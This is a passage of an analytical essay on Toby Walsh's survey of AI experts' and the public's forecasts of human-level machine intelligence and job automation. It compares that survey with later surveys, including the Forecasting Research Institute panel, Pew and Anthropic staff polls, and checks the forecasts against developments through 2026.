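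Walsh's explanation is plausible, based on a rough check using the published medians. The question about jobs covered the period to 2037. Drawing a straight line between each group's 10% and 50% dates gives the readers about a 44% chance of HLMI by 2037, and the AI experts about 13%. If people expect 17 or 18 more of the 70 occupations to be at risk if HLMI arrives by then than if it doesn't, this difference of 31 percentage points would account for the whole gap of 5.4 occupations. An increase of 17 or 18 is believable, and the largest disagreements were about professions such as law, medicine and engineering, where a machine would probably need broad abilities.

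The roboticists' answers fit it less well. The same calculation puts their probability of HLMI by 2037 at about 15%, slightly higher than the AI experts', so they should have marked slightly more occupations, but they marked two fewer. That difference may be due to chance, but it could also mean that roboticists have reasons for doubt that their HLMI dates don't reflect, such as experience of how hard it is to make a machine handle objects.

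### How the median became "2062"

In 2018 Walsh published a popular book called *2062: The World that AI Made*. The year is not among the medians in his paper, but averaging the two expert groups' medians, weighted by group size, gives 2062 for a 50% chance of HLMI and 2112 for a 90% chance. The review site Mal Warwick on Books quotes the book as giving 2112 for the 90% level and explains that 2062 is the 50% year, so Walsh seems to have treated the 301 experts as one group. He may also have had a personal reason for choosing the year. According to DW's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), his daughter would in 2062 be as old as he was when he wrote the book.

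The median of 2062 means that about half the experts thought there was at least a 50% chance of HLMI by that year. The other half gave a later date or said "never". An expert who answered 2062 still thought there was a 50% chance that HLMI would not exist by then.

Much of the publicity left out the probability. *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), a press release from Walsh's university for the launch of the book, gave 2062 as the year by which experts believe people will have built machines as intelligent as themselves. A few months later, UNSW (2018) reported on a festival talk under the headline "AI will match human intelligence by 2062 claims UNSW expert", which presented the date as Walsh's own prediction instead of a summary of other people's answers. Leigh Bureau's *2062*, a description of the book by Walsh's speakers' agency, was more careful and kept the word "likely",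 but it referred to a majority of the experts instead of half.

The milestone changed as well. Walsh had asked about machines carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A news agency story, published by Business Standard as *AI will match human intelligence by 2062*, changed this to matching people on adaptability, creativity and emotional intelligence. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson went further in an endorsement on the book's Apple Books page, calling 2062 the year machines will surpass humans in all forms of general intelligence. A machine could do most jobs competently and still fall well short of that.

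AI Impacts' table of past forecasts lists a 50% median of 2061 from another team's 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. That year is close to Walsh's 2062, which may have made his date look firmer than it was. The other team defined its milestone differently, so the similar year does not confirm Walsh's result.

Walsh has since moved towards earlier dates. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (2025), he called it reasonable to suppose that AI will match human intelligence within our children's lifetime, and said it might even happen within our own. According to a review in The Point, his 2026 book *God AI* treats smarter-than-human AI as probable within this lifetime. The Week (2019) gave his age as 55, so he would be in his late nineties in 2062.

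## Checking the forecasts against later surveys and events

### The public's dates in 2018

Walsh's non-experts had just read about AI beating poker professionals, so their early dates for HLMI might not have been typical of the public. In *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked a similar question of 2,000 American adults chosen to represent the country: how likely was it that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human within 10, 20 and 50 years? The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

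To compare these answers with those of AI researchers, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities, averaged the curves, and found that the average reached 50% in 2026. The same method gave 2061 for the 352 machine learning researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. This 35-year gap is larger than the 22-year gap between Walsh's readers and his AI experts.

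The exact year deserves little weight. Zhang and Dafoe calculated it without their survey weights, so it does not correct for overrepresented groups. Some people with no real opinion may also have answered "50%", which counts as a very early forecast when the question is about the next ten years. The researchers had also judged a harder milestone, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

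Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definitions explained the gap. They wrote that a pilot survey using the researchers' definition had given similar results, but the definition they print from that pilot describes a computer that performs as well as an average human, which is a much easier standard to meet. They also thought the gap was too large for a change of definition to explain, although wording alone has shifted researchers' own forecasts by more than 35 years. Walsh's comparison avoids this problem because his experts and readers answered the same question. The 2018 survey mainly adds the finding that early dates were common well beyond the readership of one article.

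The survey also allows a rough test of the idea that people who know more about technology expect HLMI later. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave HLMI a median probability of 50% by 2028, close to the 54% given by everyone else. The gap was wider for 2068, at 73% against 88%. These graduates still expected HLMI much sooner than AI researchers did.

### How much the wording matters

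Most respondents in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The first group gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, and the second gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks.

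Katja Grace, who led that survey in 2016, repeated it with colleagues in 2022 and 2023, and the difference persisted. In 2023 the date for tasks was 2047 and the date for occupations was 2116. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites this 69-year gap as an example of how much wording can matter. Both dates were much earlier than in the 2022 survey, when they were 2060 and 2164. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and its release seems a more likely reason for the change than any new theory of how AI will develop.

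The 2016 survey also tested the form of Walsh's question about dates. Some respondents named years for set probabilities, as Walsh's did, and others gave probabilities for set years. The two forms should give the same answers, but people who named years expected HLMI sooner. In a regression on the logarithm of the number of years until HLMI, the coefficient for Walsh's form was −0.34, so it shortened the wait by a factor of e^−0.34, or about 0.71. Walsh's AI experts gave a median 44 years away. If the same factor applied to them, the other form would have produced

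$$\frac{44}{0.71} \approx 62 \text{ years}$$

and a date of 2079 instead of 2061. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a halving of the wait. Nobody knows which form gives the more accurate forecasts, so the 2016 survey averaged the two.

Where respondents had studied mattered even more. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. This 44-year difference is twice the gap between Walsh's AI experts and his readers, and Walsh does not report where his experts came from. Seniority and citations did not predict the dates respondents gave, so the unknown mix of senior Fellows and conference authors among Walsh's roboticists is less of a concern.

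The 2016 survey's organisers saw Walsh's results as support for their own. Their median respondent said 2057, close to Walsh's 2061 and 2065, and they called his question "almost identical" to theirs. But the same paper describes their definition as more demanding than his and says that less demanding definitions should produce earlier dates, yet Walsh's dates were slightly later. His experts may have been more sceptical than the machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey, by more than the dates show, because his definition was easier to meet.

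### Who expected faster progress in 2026

By 2026, the public had become more cautious than experts on several questions about what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers a new set of questions about AI every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments.

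The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. One question used a benchmark from METR, a group that tests AI models. METR measures how long software tasks take human experts, and then finds the length of task that a model can complete with a given rate of success. The panel forecast when a model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours or more:

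| Group | Expected at the end of 2026 | Median date for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Experts and the public agreed about the near future but disagreed about what would follow. The best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected that to slightly more than double, to 3.4 hours, in eight months. Reaching 8 hours would take a similar increase, but the median expert didn't expect it until 2030. The public's medians imply a much sharper slowdown, with a doubling in 2026 and then about a decade to go from three hours to eight. Respondents may not have noticed the slowdown their answers implied, since they answered the two questions separately.

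Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate on these tasks may still be below 80%, but the public's date of 2037 already looks far too late, and the experts' date looks cautious.

The public also predicted a smaller impact from AI than the other groups did. The panel rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average was 8.1 for experts, 7.9 for superforecasters and 7.3 for the public. The superforecasters had raised their average the most, by 0.4.

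In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between Anthropic's staff and American adults. In August 2026, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

These staff are not a general sample of experts. They chose to work at an AI company and have a stake in its success, and many are not researchers, since the survey covered every department. They may also know things about coming models that outsiders don't. A forum post summarising the report in Korean, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives further details. The 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people join voluntarily. Depending on the question, 12–21% of them answered "don't know", and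 the analysis left those answers out. Counting them would lower the adults' 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the pollster repeated the survey with a new sample in September, the figure was 44%, up from 39%.

Walsh asked about machines doing most professions, while the questions in 2026 were about software tasks, scientific discoveries and AI's overall importance. A person could expect HLMI by 2040 and still give a late date for a software benchmark they have never heard of. Only asking comparable groups Walsh's question again would show whether the public and the experts have swapped positions since his survey.

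The experts' long-term dates, by contrast, look surprisingly similar to Walsh's. The panel considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. To get an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach

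$$\frac{0.50}{0.80} = 62.5\%$$

which is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, or about 2057. This combines medians from separate questions, so it is only a rough figure. It is just four years before the date Walsh's AI experts gave in 2017, but AGI in this sense requires much more skill than HLMI and leaves out physical work, so the two dates can't show how far opinion has moved.

### A dispute about three scenarios

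The panel has also had trouble with wording. In its first round, in 2025, it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The Institute reported the average answer as a probability rather than as a share of panellists, writing that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

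Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. In that case, 80% of the panel would choose "rapid", and otherwise only 10% would. The average share to expect is

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 24\%$$

but the most likely share is 10%. The same belief could lead a careful respondent to write either number, and someone who misread the question might write 20%. The Institute corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The AGI question also depends on what panellists will agree on, but it asks for the probability of a majority, so it doesn't have this fault.

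Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress than that still had to divide their answer among the three scenarios. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and that asking about the panel's future votes lets the Institute score the answers. Murphy added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The scoring argument is reasonable, but the slow scenario may still have shifted people's idea of normal progress. Asking some panellists about a different set of scenarios would test for that.

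### Expectations about jobs

On jobs, the gap between public and expert views has stayed closer to its earlier direction. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys conducted between August and October 2024. In these, 64% of the public and 39% of the experts said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

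Both of Pew's samples have advantages over Walsh's. Pew recruited its 5,410 adults by randomly selecting home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the population. Its 1,013 experts had written papers or given talks for 21 AI conferences. These conferences covered business, policy and social science as well as technical research, so some of the experts knew more about how employers adopt technology than a typical author at Walsh's conferences. But as in Walsh's survey, the experts' answers represent only those who replied.

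The results for individual occupations are more mixed. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers. For truck drivers, 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among doctors, teachers and musicians, though fewer than half of the public expected losses in any of the three. The result for doctors fits Walsh's survey, in which readers marked physicians and surgeons as at risk of automation more often than experts did.

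Pew's question differs from Walsh's because an expert who expects AI to automate many jobs and create even more new ones would answer no to Pew, but could still have marked 50 of Walsh's 70 occupations as at risk of automation. The public seems to doubt that new jobs will follow. In an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 US adults, people who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but people who did not expect it to create more jobs outnumbered those who did by 30 points (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

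These findings make it harder to accept Walsh's explanation that his experts marked fewer jobs as at risk because they expected HLMI later than the public did. In the recent surveys, the public tends to expect slower progress than experts do but more job loss, so a belief in rapid progress can't be the main reason for its pessimism. This conclusion is uncertain because the surveys used different people and questions.

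Within each group, however, Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was very similar among US workers and Anthropic staff. Walsh could have run a similar test by comparing experts and readers who gave the same date for HLMI. The finding supports his second conjecture, that expectations about machines and about jobs are linked, better than his own graph does, but it does not explain why experts as a group are less worried about jobs.

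### The forecasters' record so far

Walsh's respondents judged which jobs were at risk over two decades, so their answers can't be scored until early 2037. Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can be partly checked now. The public respondents in Zhang and Dafoe's survey put the chance of HLMI by 2026 at 50%, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 put it at roughly 10%. As 2026 ends, machines still can't do most of the economy's physical work, so HLMI as either survey defined it has not arrived. The researchers had given this outcome a chance of about 90% and the public 50%, so it favours the researchers by less than two to one, which is weak evidence. Part of their advantage also comes from their stricter definition of HLMI.

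Forecasts of narrower abilities are easier to check, and experts have often been too cautious in making them. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to be able to write high-school essays by 2026, but language models were doing so by the end of 2022. A more systematic test comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022 with 169 people, both superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. According to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), 38 of the questions had known answers by mid-2025, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

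Forecasters did worse on AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that they underestimated progress, the superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters may have learned from this, since by 2026 those on the Institute's panel were giving earlier dates than the experts for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks. The results are evidence against treating an expert's caution about AI as a sign of accuracy. But scoring well on an exam is a long way from automating a job, and the tournament does not show how well experts forecast job automation.

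In 2018, Walsh listed manipulation, common-sense reasoning and understanding natural language as fundamental difficulties for AI and robotics, and recommended more effort to manage the public's expectations of progress. Understanding language is no longer a fundamental difficulty. Models in late 2026 answer detailed questions about long documents, follow complicated written instructions, and write long technical documents, which Walsh had thought a long way off. Handling objects remains much harder, so the surveyed experts' doubts about automating manual work have held up better than Walsh's doubts about writing.

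The readers, most of whom had marked technical writers as at risk, therefore better predicted what machines would be able to do in that job. The occupation may still not count as automated in 2037, since firms may keep technical writers to interview engineers, check drafts and take responsibility for errors.

Employment figures, such as the growth projections that Walsh cited, can't show whether the forecasts were right either. Suppose software doubles what each writer can produce and firms order 2.2 times as much documentation. Employment then grows by 10% (2.2 / 2 = 1.1), even though each document takes half as much human work. If firms order only 1.5 times as much, employment falls by a quarter with the same software.

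So far, there is little evidence of large job losses. In 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a study of occupations that writers on automation often name as threatened. The bureau looked at their employment since 1999 and at projections to 2029, and found little support for the idea that job losses were speeding up in general. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market as of July 2026.

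Berkowitz mentions an August 2026 survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. This is compatible with McCrory's view. If each respondent knew 100 workers and the losses were spread evenly, a quarter of respondents would know someone who had lost a job to AI even if only about 0.3% of workers had. A change that small would be hard to see in national statistics.
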